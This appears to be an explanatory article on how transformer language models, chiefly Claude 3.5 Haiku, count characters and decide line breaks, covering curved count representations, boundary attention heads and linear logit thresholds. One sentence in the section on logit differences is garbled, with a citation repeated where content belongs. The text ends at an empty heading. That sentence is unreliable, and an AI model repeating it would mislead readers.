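# How transformers turn nonlinear internal estimates into linear decision thresholds

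## What does it mean for a transformer to decide by a threshold?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, line breaks), each represented by an integer, and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Some of these predictions depend on a yes-or-no choice about amounts, such as whether one number is larger than another or whether the next word still fits on the line. The network must first estimate the amounts, and the estimates are usually nonlinear functions of the input. A simple rule called a linear threshold can then make the choice by picking one option when a weighted sum of coordinates exceeds a constant. The boundary between the options is a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in the many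 dimensions of a language model. Two classes of points are linearly separable if one hyperplane can divide them.

Researchers have worked this out in most detail for linebreaking. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first put online in October 2025, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Such text is very common in training data because source code, email archives and court rulings are full of it. Even a 70-million-parameter model can learn the task. Michaud and colleagues, whom the paper cites, grouped the skills of a model that size into clusters, and predicting newlines in fixed-width text was one of the top 400.

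### The aluminum and tin prompts

The running example is a pair of three-line prompts about engineers who choose a chemical element. The text follows an unstated limit of 50 characters per line, and the first two lines have 49 and 47 characters. In one prompt, the third line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called" and stops there, at 42 characters. The other prompt is identical except that it has 50 in place of 13. Element 50 is tin, which fits on the line. Element 13 is aluminum, which would run one character over, so the correct next token there is a newline.

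| | Tin prompt | Aluminum prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Character count at "called" | 42 | 42 |
| Line width | 50 | 50 |
| Characters remaining | 8 | 8 |
| Length of the next word, with its space | 4 | 9 |
| Line length if the word follows | 46 | 51 |
| Correct next token | tin | newline |

The character count is the number of characters since the last newline, including the current token. The line width is the maximum length implied by the earlier lines, and the characters remaining are the width minus the count. The input contains none of these numbers. Tokens aren't labeled with their lengths, and the model can't see a page margin. To estimate the length of the next word, the model must first predict the word, which here requires some knowledge of chemistry.

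The text doesn't fully determine the line width. As Gurnee and colleagues note, each newline sets a lower bound, because the line before it fit, and an upper bound, because the next word did not. The first line has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have made it 53. The limit is therefore between 49 and 52, and the second line doesn't narrow this range. With a space before it and a full stop after it, "aluminum" needs ten characters and would fit only if the limit were 52. A newline is therefore likely but not certain, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gives it a probability of 0.79.

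The researchers drew an attribution graph, which shows how the model's internal features excite or inhibit one another on a single prompt. For the aluminum prompt, the graph has three stages. First, the lengths of individual tokens add up to a character count and a line width. These two then combine into an estimate of the characters remaining. Finally, features that raise the probability of a newline combine this estimate with the planned next word.

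### The parts of the network

At each token position a transformer keeps one long vector, the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position, and every layer adds something to it:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the now common way of interpreting this sum. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through one linear projection and adds its result back through another. What a layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. Different layers can keep their information separate by using different subspaces (small sets of directions and all their combinations).

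Attention heads move information between positions. The query-key part (QK) of a head determines where it takes information from. It scores the current position against itself and each earlier position, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output-value part (OV) determines what the head copies. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the head's output at position i as the sum over j of a(i,j) · x(j) · W_OV, where a(i,j) is the weight, x(j) is the state at position j and W_OV is a fixed matrix. Linebreaking depends on attention heads because the evidence for the line width is at earlier newlines, but the model makes its choice at "called".

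The MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, or feedforward layers) process each position separately. Each neuron takes the dot product of the state with a weight vector, applies a nonlinear function, and adds its output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. If the function is zero up to some point and then rises, the neuron acts as a threshold. A model can therefore make a comparison in an intermediate layer and write the outcome into the stream for later layers to use.

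Layers read from and write to the residual stream linearly. Nonlinear estimates can arise in the attention weights, the neurons of the MLPs, and the normalisation that precedes each layer. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this for attention with a thought experiment. If we run a model that has only attention layers, record its attention weights, and run it again with the weights frozen at those values, the output scores in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

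### Features, probes and principal components

Dictionary learning is one way to find a quantity such as the character count inside these vectors. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a very large learned set. A feature is useful when it is active for a recognisable property of the input. Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features. One of the features active on the word "called" responds to character counts between about 35 and 55.

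A second way is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts the quantity from the state. The usual score for a linear probe is R-squared, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared errors to the squared errors from always guessing the average. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average. A linear probe for the character count, fitted to the residual stream of Claude 3.5 Haiku after layer 1, reached an R-squared of 0.985.

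An R-squared of 0.985 is not precise enough for this purpose. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, it would leave a typical error of a little over five characters, and "aluminum" overshoots the limit by only one. The researchers also trained probes that choose among the 150 possible counts, and these had a root mean squared error of 5. Moreover, a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. The count also runs along a curve in the model, even though a linear probe fits it well.

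The first principal component of a set of points is the direction along which they vary most. Each later component is the direction at right angles to all the earlier ones that captures the most remaining variation. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states for each count from 1 to 150, the first six components accounted for 95% of the variance. Those six dimensions form a small subspace, since 150 points can spread over 149 dimensions.

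### The last step is always linear

After the final layer the network normalises the state at the last position. Call the result h. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of h with that vector is the token's score, its logit. Write n for the unembedding vector of the newline and a for that of "aluminum". Leaving aside any added constant for now,

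logit(newline) − logit(aluminum) = h · n − h · a = h · (n − a)

The model ranks the newline above the other option exactly when this number, the dot product of n − a with the state h, is positive. This rule is a linear threshold on h, and n − a is its readout direction.

Only such differences matter. The softmax makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the logit, so adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, and the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives this identity as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025)

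On the aluminum prompt, the newline has a probability of 0.79, which leaves at most 0.21 for "aluminum", so the logit difference between the two tokens is at least 1.3.

The difference can also be split into contributions from each head and MLP layer. The final state is a sum of everything the layers have added, and a dot product distributes over a sum, so each component contributes its own term to h · (n − a). Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit difference attribution. A positive term means that the component raises the first token's logit relative to the second's. The split is exact only if the scaling factor of the final normalisation is held fixed, since that factor depends on the whole state.

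A real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, and to win, the newline has to beat every one of them. Token j has the highest logit when

h · (u(j) − u(k)) + b(j) − b(k) > 0 for every other token k

where u stands for the unembedding vectors and b for the biases, if the model has any. Each inequality confines h to one side of a hyperplane, a half-space. The region where token j wins is the intersection of all these half-spaces, which *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) derives as a convex polytope. Convexity has a concrete meaning here: if two states both lead to a newline, so does every state on the straight line between them.

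*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) identifies the pattern of regions as a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram. In an ordinary Voronoi diagram, each point belongs to the nearest centre. In a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram, each centre also has a weight, and a point belongs to the centre with the smallest squared distance minus weight. Here token j has its centre at u(j)/2 and the weight b(j) + |u(j)|²/4, so the squared distance from h minus the weight equals |h|² − logit(j). Since |h|² is the same for all tokens, h belongs to the token with the highest logit.

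It follows that one hyperplane can separate the regions of any two tokens. This does not hold in general for groups of tokens, for which Ma and Wolfinger give a separate condition. In linebreaking, the choice between a newline and "aluminum" is therefore a single linear threshold, but the choice between a newline and any word sets one convex region against the union of all the others, and the boundary may have many faces. Describing the second choice as a single threshold does little harm on the aluminum prompt, because one word is the obvious candidate. Gurnee and colleagues say they did not study the case of several plausible next words with different lengths.

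### Where the constant comes from

A threshold needs a constant, but h · (n − a) > 0 doesn't seem to have one, since its boundary passes through the origin. The rule "break if the word is longer than the room left" works without a constant only if length and room are both measured from zero, so that the threshold for length minus room is also zero. If the model stores each as a deviation from its average, the threshold shifts by the difference between the averages, and the model needs a source for that number.

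The obvious source of the threshold is a bias on the logits, b(newline) − b(aluminum). BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, has such a bias, but GPT-2 does not, and Ma and Wolfinger report that it is typically set to zero in prevailing language models.

The final normalisation can also supply a constant. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned shift vector β. The dot product of β with n − a is the same for every input, so it acts as a constant for that pair of tokens. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of this shift. In GPT-2 small it pushes predictions towards frequent words: its dot product with each word's vector has a rank correlation of 0.78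 with the word's frequency. Removing the shift raised the divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies in the training text from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small, but only to 0.17 in the two largest versions. Larger models therefore seem to depend much less on this source of the constant.

Without either of these, a model can still set a threshold by keeping a direction in the residual stream whose value never changes. Elhage and colleagues note that a dimension that is always one can simulate any bias. If the state is (x, 1) and the readout direction is (w, −t), their dot product is w · x − t, which is positive exactly when w · x exceeds t.

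Normalisation divides by a positive number, which never changes the sign of a score. In a model without a shift vector β or output biases, the boundary is therefore a hyperplane in both the raw and the normalised residual stream. This case includes RMSNorm, the variant in Llama 2, which normally has no β. With a β, the constant term in raw coordinates scales with the standard deviation of the state, so the boundary is exactly flat only after normalisation.

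### What the architecture leaves open

Even a transformer with random weights chooses between two tokens by the sign of h · (n − a), so finding that the last step is linear reveals nothing specific to linebreaking or any other skill. The architecture guarantees that a separating hyperplane exists, and during training the model learns to place cases on the correct side of it.

A single linear threshold can easily fail. Suppose the values for the room left were arranged around a full circle. Along any fixed direction they would rise and then fall again, so no direction could rank them from least to most, and no single linear threshold would work for words of every length.

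Some evidence suggests that models do much of this arranging in the late layers. *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (2026) applied the final unembedding to the states of every layer, over 256,577 token positions. At layers 4 to 20, the margins between tokens were close to zero and had no relation to the final prediction error. At layers 24 to 28, many positions that the model eventually predicted correctly were still ambiguous. By layers 31 and 32, a penalty computed from the margins tracked the final error closely, with a rank correlation of 0.836. The paper warns against treating these intermediate scores as a classifier that the model uses, and an early layer may well hold a clear estimate in directions that the final readout ignores. We need to explain how the earlier layers turn a list of integers into a count, a width and a word length, and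 how they place these so that a linear rule gives the right answer across line widths and words.

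## How does a model keep count of the characters in a line?

The model builds its character count in the first few layers. To study this, Gurnee and colleagues needed text with a known count at every token and a line width they could vary. They took varied prose, removed all the newlines, and wrapped it again at a fixed width, breaking each line at the last word boundary within the limit. They used 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to all of them, and by the third line it predicted newlines in the correct places with high probability.

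### Ten features for 150 counts

The researchers averaged the activation of each dictionary feature at each character count. Ten features in layers 1 and 2 had smooth averages that varied strongly with the count. Each is active over one range of counts and fades gradually at the edges. Neighbouring ranges overlap, so two features are active for most counts. At the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, the features for counts of about 35 to 55 and about 45 to 65 are both active. Their relative strengths indicate the count more precisely than either range alone.

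The ranges widen as the count grows, an effect the paper calls dilation. Humans and animals also perceive larger numbers less precisely, so 5 and 10 are easier to tell apart than 90 and 95. The paper compares the features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular place. Dictionaries of other sizes produced features with very similar ranges, so the set of ten isn't specific to one dictionary. Some features depend on more than the character count. Of three that cover about 20 to 45 characters, one is active at every line width, one is more active on long lines, and one is most active near the end of the line.

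The average layer 2 states for the 150 counts trace a curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions of the six-dimensional count subspace and a more complicated twist in the other three. When the researchers rebuilt each state from the ten features alone and averaged again, they got almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions. The ten features therefore describe the curve coarsely. Changing the state within the six-dimensional subspace also changes the prediction of a newline, which shows that the model uses this subspace.

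### Why a good linear fit does not mean a straight line

The linear probe measures only one coordinate of each state, so its R-squared of 0.985 does not establish that the model stores the count as a distance along one direction. For example, if the state for count c were (c, cos c, sin c), the states would lie on a helix. A probe that reads the first coordinate would have an R-squared of exactly 1, although no three of the states would lie on a straight line.

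A curve can give a high R-squared even if none of its coordinates grows in proportion to the count. If the counts are placed at equal steps around a semicircle, from −90° to 90°, the vertical coordinate is the sine of the angle, which rises all the way but flattens at both ends. The best linear prediction of the count from this coordinate has an R-squared of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. The model's curve is not a semicircle, and the match with the measured 0.985 is a coincidence, but the example shows that we can infer little about a curve's shape from an R-squared of 0.985.

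In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in word embeddings, the vectors that simple language models learn for single words. The embeddings of historical years vary as sine and cosine waves along their principal components. A linear probe can still recover the year by combining several of these waves, and each faster wave makes its estimate more precise.

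The ten features are evidence against a straight line. Each feature takes a weighted sum of the state's coordinates and is active when the sum exceeds a threshold. If the counts lay in order on a straight line, any such sum would either rise or fall steadily with the count. A feature could then be active above some count or below it, but not between 35 and 55 only. On a curve this is easy. If the state contains both c and c², the sum

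−c² + 90c − 1925 = −(c − 35)(c − 55)

is positive exactly when c is between 35 and 55, and it is linear in the two coordinates.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) uses the general form of this argument to explain why a model might spread a one-dimensional quantity over many dimensions. If the state contains the powers of a quantity up to some degree, a linear readout can compute any polynomial of that degree. Each layer reads the stream linearly, so it can extract more from a curved encoding of an estimate than from a straight one, which supports only "more than t" and "less than t".

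### Why one direction is too few

The second reason Gurnee and colleagues give for curvature is resolution. Suppose the model stored count c as a vector of length cδ along a fixed direction. It could tell 41 from 42 only if δ were larger than the noise, but the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Limiting the length of the longest vector would shrink δ and make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

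Normalisation makes this worse because it keeps only the direction of the state. Suppose the rest of the state is a fixed vector at right angles to the count direction and ten times as long as δ. The angle between the whole state and that fixed vector is then arctan(c/10). Going from a count of 1 to 2 turns the state by 5.6 degrees, but going from 149 to 150 turns it by only 0.026 degrees. In this example, the total turn stays below 90 degrees however high the count goes. For a straight line in any position, it can't exceed 180 degrees.

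The opposite extreme is to give each count its own direction, at right angles to all the others. All the vectors could then have the same length, but they would take up 150 dimensions, which the model also needs for everything else. This scheme also handles estimation errors badly. If the estimate is 43 and the true count is 42, a later layer that reads the direction for 42 gets no signal, just as it would if the estimate were 120. A useful code gives nearby counts similar vectors while keeping distant counts clearly distinct.

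A curve that bends through a few dimensions can keep all its points about equally far from the origin, so no vector has to be very long, while its bends keep distant counts apart. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the curve represents 150 counts in six dimensions.

### Where the ripples come from

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two vectors are, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The average states for two counts have a high cosine similarity when the counts are close. As the counts move apart, the similarity falls below zero and later rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, after the oscillations that follow a sharp peak in signal processing. They found it in the average states, in the weights of the 150-way probes, and in the output directions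 of the ten features.

The paper uses a simplified case to show that ringing comes from fitting many points into few dimensions. It places n counts on a circle to avoid end points. Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to those of its near neighbours and at right angles to all the rest. The similarity of counts i and j is then a function f(d) of only their distance d around the circle, with a narrow peak at zero. The matrix of these similarities is circulant, meaning that each row is the previous row shifted by one place.

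Every circulant matrix has the same eigenvectors, namely a constant and pairs of sine and cosine waves that go around the circle once, twice, three times and so on. The eigenvalue λ(m) of the waves that go around m times is the corresponding Fourier coefficient of f, the amount of that wave in the peak. We can therefore write the similarity as

f(d) = (1/n) · [λ(0) + 2λ(1) cos(2πd/n) + 2λ(2) cos(4πd/n) + …]

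With n dimensions available, the model could keep every term. With only k dimensions, the best approximation in the least-squares sense keeps the k largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. For a narrow, bell-shaped peak, these belong to the slowest waves and are nearly equal. If k is 5, the constant and the first two pairs of waves remain. After we rescale the vectors to length one, their similarity is approximately

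[1 + 2 cos(2πd/n) + 2 cos(4πd/n)] / 5

For 150 counts on a circle, this gives:

| Distance between two counts | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in five dimensions | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

In 150 dimensions, all the values beyond the narrow peak would be zero. The approximation leaves swings at a distance because it drops the faster waves that would have cancelled them. It also widens the peak, so counts 15 apart look fairly similar. The similarities between a set of vectors fix their arrangement up to a rotation or reflection, so the twisting curve and the ringing describe the same arrangement.

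Gurnee and colleagues also produced this pattern in a simulation, without the algebra. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, with two cycles of ringing in the similarities between them. In three dimensions, the curve resembled the seam of a baseball.

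Real counts run from 1 to 150 and do not wrap around, so the circle is only an approximation. The researchers tested how well pure waves describe the measured curve. The waves explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which by definition capture as much variance as possible. Part of the gap is due to dilation, because the features widen as the count grows while a wave's wavelength stays the same. The fit supports the Fourier description of the curve, but it doesn't prove that training produced the curve for the reason proposed in the toy model, because the researchers chose the target similarity f themselves and the language model's designers never specified one.

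On this account, a narrower peak should come with stronger ringing. This prediction does hold across layers, as the central peak of the similarities gets narrower from layer 0 to layer 3 while the secondary peaks get higher.

The wave form also allows one fixed linear map to move every count forward by s places. The map rotates the m-th pair of waves by an angle of 2πms/n, which slides the whole curve along itself. An arbitrary bent curve has no such map. An attention head can apply a linear map of this kind when it compares the count with the line width.

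### How attention heads add up characters

The count starts from the lengths of single tokens, which the model's embeddings encode after training. The vectors for lengths 1 to 14 form a rough circle in their first two principal components and oscillate in the third. These three components account for 70% of the variance.

Adding the lengths up is awkward for an attention head. Its attention weights sum to one, so it computes an average, and the average token length is about the same in a short line as in a long one. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple construction that gets around this with the previous newline. Each token since the newline gets a small fixed weight α, and the newline gets whatever is left. The head outputs nothing for the newline. For every other token it outputs a vector in one fixed direction u, as long as the token has characters. After j tokens the head's output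 is

(1 − αj) · 0 + α · (sum of the token lengths) · u = α · (character count) · u

The newline acts as an attention sink, taking the unused weight, which turns the average into a sum. If each token gets a weight α of 0.05, a count of 42 gives a vector of length 2.1. This construction fails once a line has more than 1/α tokens, here 20. It also puts the counts on a ray, so it has a ray's resolution problems.

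The heads in layer 0 of Claude 3.5 Haiku use the newline as a sink too, but each has its own offset. For the first few tokens of a line (s tokens), a head puts all its attention on the newline. It then spreads its attention over a window of up to r recent tokens. If all its attention is on the newline, the line has at most about s tokens so far, and the head's output favours a count of about 4s characters, since a token averages about four characters. If none of its attention is on the newline, the line has at least about s + r tokens, and the output favours about 4(s + r) characters. The head then adjusts this estimate for the lengths of the tokens in its window.

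The paper examines one head, L0H1. For about the first four tokens of a line, the head attends to the newline. After that, its attention spreads over the previous four to eight tokens. The table shows which character counts the head's output supports, measured with the 150-way probes.

| Attention of L0H1 | Counts it makes more likely | Counts it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| All on the newline | 5 to 20 | 30 to 80 |
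| None on the newline, short tokens in the window (under 4 characters) | 10 to 35 | above 40 |
| None on the newline, long tokens in the window (5 characters or more) | above 40 | 10 to 35 |

The first row makes sense because three tokens usually have about 15 characters and rarely more than 30. When none of the attention is on the newline, the head starts from a default of 40, about eight tokens of five characters each, then corrects it using the token lengths. The paper also gives the average token length as 4.5, which would make the default 36, so the rule is only a rough description. When part of the attention is on the newline, the output lies between these cases in proportion to the attention weights, because a head's output is a weighted average.

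The last line of the aluminum prompt has seven words, counting "13", before the model has to choose. With roughly one token per word and one for the comma, that is about eight tokens. L0H1 would be near the end of its range, and its default of 40 would already be close to the true count of 42. On a 30-token line, this head would be of little use because its output would no longer depend on how far back the newline is. Other heads have different offsets and cover other parts of the line.

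Each layer 0 head writes almost along a single ray, and yet their sum is a curve. The offsets explain how this happens. Write the sum as

x(c) = g₁(c) · u₁ + g₂(c) · u₂ + …

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the directions of the heads, and each g changes mostly over its own range of counts. Near the start of the line, the head with the smallest offset changes fastest, so the point moves along u₁. Further on, that head's output levels off and the next head takes over, so the point turns towards u₂. With enough heads the path bends smoothly through several dimensions. A single head could not do this from token embeddings with little curvature, because it only averages its inputs and applies a fixed linear map.

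The layer 1 heads use the newline and the token lengths too, and they can also read the rough count that layer 0 has written. Each head's output is therefore a curve, and together the heads sharpen the estimate. To measure the improvement, Gurnee and colleagues projected the summed outputs of the heads onto the 150 probes and took the highest-scoring count as the prediction. The R-squared was 0.93 for the five most important heads in layer 0 and 0.97 for eleven heads in the first two layers. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, these values would correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 7.5 characters.

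This analysis leaves out the MLP layers because the researchers found that the attention outputs affect the representation of the count four times as much as the MLPs do. The MLPs still account for a fifth of the effect, which is not negligible when a single character can decide whether "aluminum" fits.

### Other quantities on curves

Language models also place dates, years, colours and numbers on curves. The shape that activations trace as a quantity changes is called a *feature manifold*. Modell and colleagues formalise this idea by treating a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as years on a line or dates around a circle. They assume a continuous one-to-one match between these values and directions in the model. The directions must then form the same kind of shape, a curve for years and a closed loop for dates, although that shape can bend.

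Modell and colleagues' second assumption is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their vectors is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance between the values. The squared gap between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their similarity. When two values are a small distance D apart, the similarity is about 1 + g′(0)D², so the gap is about √(−2g′(0)) · D. The factor in front of D is the same everywhere on the curve, so adding up many small steps gives a length along the curve that is proportional to the distance between the values. Straight-line distance through the space can misrepresent how far apart the values are, because a rippled curve may bend back towards itself.

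They tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. The order of the points along the curve matched the order of the years with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the spacing did not match because recent years were further apart. When the researchers measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation between distances along the curve and distances between years rose to 0.99. They chose the logarithmic scale after the plain one had failed, so the result is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The pattern resembles the dilation of the character count, in that the model has the finest resolution near a natural reference point, which is the present for years and the start of the line for characters.

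Karkada and colleagues explain the waves differently. In ordinary text, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the number of months between them. The table of these frequencies, suitably normalised, is therefore close to a circulant matrix. Word embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of this table, so months end up on a circle. For historical years, which have a beginning and an end, the same reasoning gives a rippled open curve. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives a sphere for the positions of celestial objects.

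The algebra is the same as in the derivation of ringing, but this explanation starts from the statistics of text instead of a shortage of dimensions. It doesn't transfer directly to the character count, because a count of 42 is not a word and has no neighbours in the text whose frequencies the model could learn. The shortage of dimensions and the need to distinguish counts still explain linebreaking better.

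Some evidence suggests that models use such curves in their later computations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports the effects of moving activations step by step between the average points for different values of a concept. The outputs changed smoothly along the way on tasks such as describing a temperature in words or naming a colour from its numerical code.

Not every ordered quantity has a rippled curve, though. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) report one-dimensional manifolds for bracket depth and table columns in three open models, but no coherent one for the size of numbers. For the first two, a single principal component accounted for over 90% of the variance of the averages, so their shape is closer to a straight line than to the six-dimensional curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

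The closest relative of the count curve is the number helix, which Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three models with six to eight billion parameters, add two numbers below 100. They fitted the state at the token for a number a with nine functions:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

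The part proportional to the number a gives its size. The waves with a period of 10 give its last digit, and those with a period of 2 show whether it is even.

To check that GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers gave it a sum with a wrong first number and replaced the state at that number with a version from the correct sum. They then measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose.

| What replaced the state in GPT-J | Largest average rise in the logit |
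|---|---|
| The complete state from the correct sum | 8.34 |
| Helix with nine functions | 7.21 |
| Waves only | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The waves account for most of the helix's effect, and the proportional part adds little. The polynomial did poorly, so not just any curve will work. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the good result does not come from the flexibility of fitting with nine functions.

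Waves suit addition because adding numbers corresponds to adding angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds like a clock. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into the logit of the answer. The helix is less complete on other tasks. It did worse than the principal components on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the states probably contain structure that the helix's nine functions don't capture.

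The number helix and the count curve both consist largely of waves, but their wavelengths differ. The helix has short periods tied to the decimal system, so numbers ten apart share part of their code. This helps with addition, where an exact sum requires the correct last digit. The count curve has long waves that extend over much of the line, so neighbouring counts have similar codes. This suits a comparison with the line width, where an error of one character usually does no harm but an error of ten often does.

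## How does it compare two counts to find the room left?

At the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, the model has a character count of 42 and must compare it with the line width to compute how much room is left. The count is in the state at "called", but the line width is in the states at earlier newlines. Only attention moves information between positions, so an attention head is the natural place for the comparison. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that compare the two, which they named boundary heads. A boundary head responds when the character count comes within a certain distance of the line width.

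The researchers found the first of these heads through the attribution graph, where strong links ran from features at the previous newline to features that predict a newline. They split the head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The leading feature at the newline was active when the previous line had 40 to 60 characters, and the leading feature at the current token was active for counts of 35 to 50. This pair alone gives a very coarse estimate, anywhere from 25 characters remaining to a line already 10 characters too long.

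### Where the model keeps the width

Newline tokens have their own family of features, which respond to line width, the number of characters between a newline and the one before it. Each is active over one range of widths, much as each count feature is active over one range of counts. Before studying features, the researchers tried to understand the task with probes and activation patching alone, and made little progress. They say this was partly because they did not expect the model to represent the line width only on the newline.

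The heads that compute the width are partly different from those that count characters. The counting heads leave their unused attention on the previous newline, which probably has to change when the current token is itself a newline. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined one of the width heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This head attends from each newline to an earlier one and computes the width with help from counting heads in the previous layer.

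The same head has two uses unrelated to linebreaking. When the tokenizer splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", the head attends from the second piece to the first. It also links the pieces of long words. When Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs, the three uses formed separate clusters. Removing the head would therefore disrupt the other two uses as well as the model's handling of line width.

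Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found evidence that a model uses a length stored in this way, in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, two random strings of equal length (30, 40 or 50 characters) and had it predict where a third would end. They then replaced the activations at the closing delimiters of the first two strings with activations from a prompt with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model now predicted an end close to the shorter length. A closing delimiter marks the end of a string as a newline marks the end of a line, but the model and the task are different, so this supports the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku only indirectly.

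In some models, information about the width also reaches ordinary tokens early on. In *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds*, Hickok, Al Dalahmah and colleagues (2026) averaged the layer 4 states of Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B for every combination of line width and position in the line, leaving out the newlines. The averages formed a surface with recognisable edges at the smallest and largest widths. If the states had depended only on position, the averages would have formed a curve instead. A later layer could in principle compare width and position at a single token without a boundary head, but Hickok and colleagues did not test whether the models do this.

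### Turning one curve onto the other

An attention head multiplies the current state x by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and an earlier state y by a matrix W_K to get a key. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the attention score is

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) y

The product in brackets is the QK matrix. It determines which counts match which widths.

Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for the line width, one per value, to go with the 150 they already had for the character count. They compared the directions of the two sets in the residual stream. Then they passed the count probes through a boundary head's W_Q and the width probes through its W_K, and compared them again.

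| Where the probes are compared | Highest cosine similarity | Pairs that match best |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | about 0.25 | count equal to width |
| Query-key space of a boundary head | close to 1 | count slightly below width |
| Query-key space of a random head in the same layer | almost no structure | no clear pattern |

A cosine similarity of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees, so even the best-matching directions in the residual stream are far apart. The boundary head brings the two curves together and slides one along the other, so that a count lines up with a width a few characters larger. The paper calls this a twist, and a single matrix can perform it because the count curve consists largely of waves. The random head, a useful control, shows that projecting the probes into a smaller space does not produce the match by itself.

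As a result, the head attends strongly to the newline when the count is just below the width. Because the offset is in the weights, one head can detect the end of a line at many widths. It can also work with other separators, such as double newlines or the vertical bars in tables. The QK matrix sets the offset, and the OV part separately copies the type of separator.

### A worked example on a circle

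The simplest case has a single wave. Put both quantities on a circle with period T, so that count i has the coordinates (cos(2πi/T), sin(2πi/T)) and width k has the same coordinates with k in place of i. The head turns the count vector forward by e characters, an angle of 2πe/T. The dot product of the turned count vector with the width vector is

cos(2π(i + e)/T) · cos(2πk/T) + sin(2π(i + e)/T) · sin(2πk/T) = cos(2π(k − i − e)/T)

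The score depends only on k − i, the number of characters remaining, and is highest when this difference equals e. The head in effect subtracts i from k using a rotation and a dot product.

Let T be 60, so that each character corresponds to 6 degrees. In the aluminum prompt, i is 42 and k is 50. A head with an offset of 3 gets

cos(2π(50 − 42 − 3)/60) = cos 30° = 0.87

and a head with an offset of 11 gets

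cos(2π(50 − 42 − 11)/60) = cos(−18°) = 0.95

A count of 92 on a line of width 100 would produce the same two scores. The table gives the scores for other distances from the end of the line.

| Characters remaining | 17 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with an offset of 3 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Score with an offset of 11 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

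### Would a straight line do?

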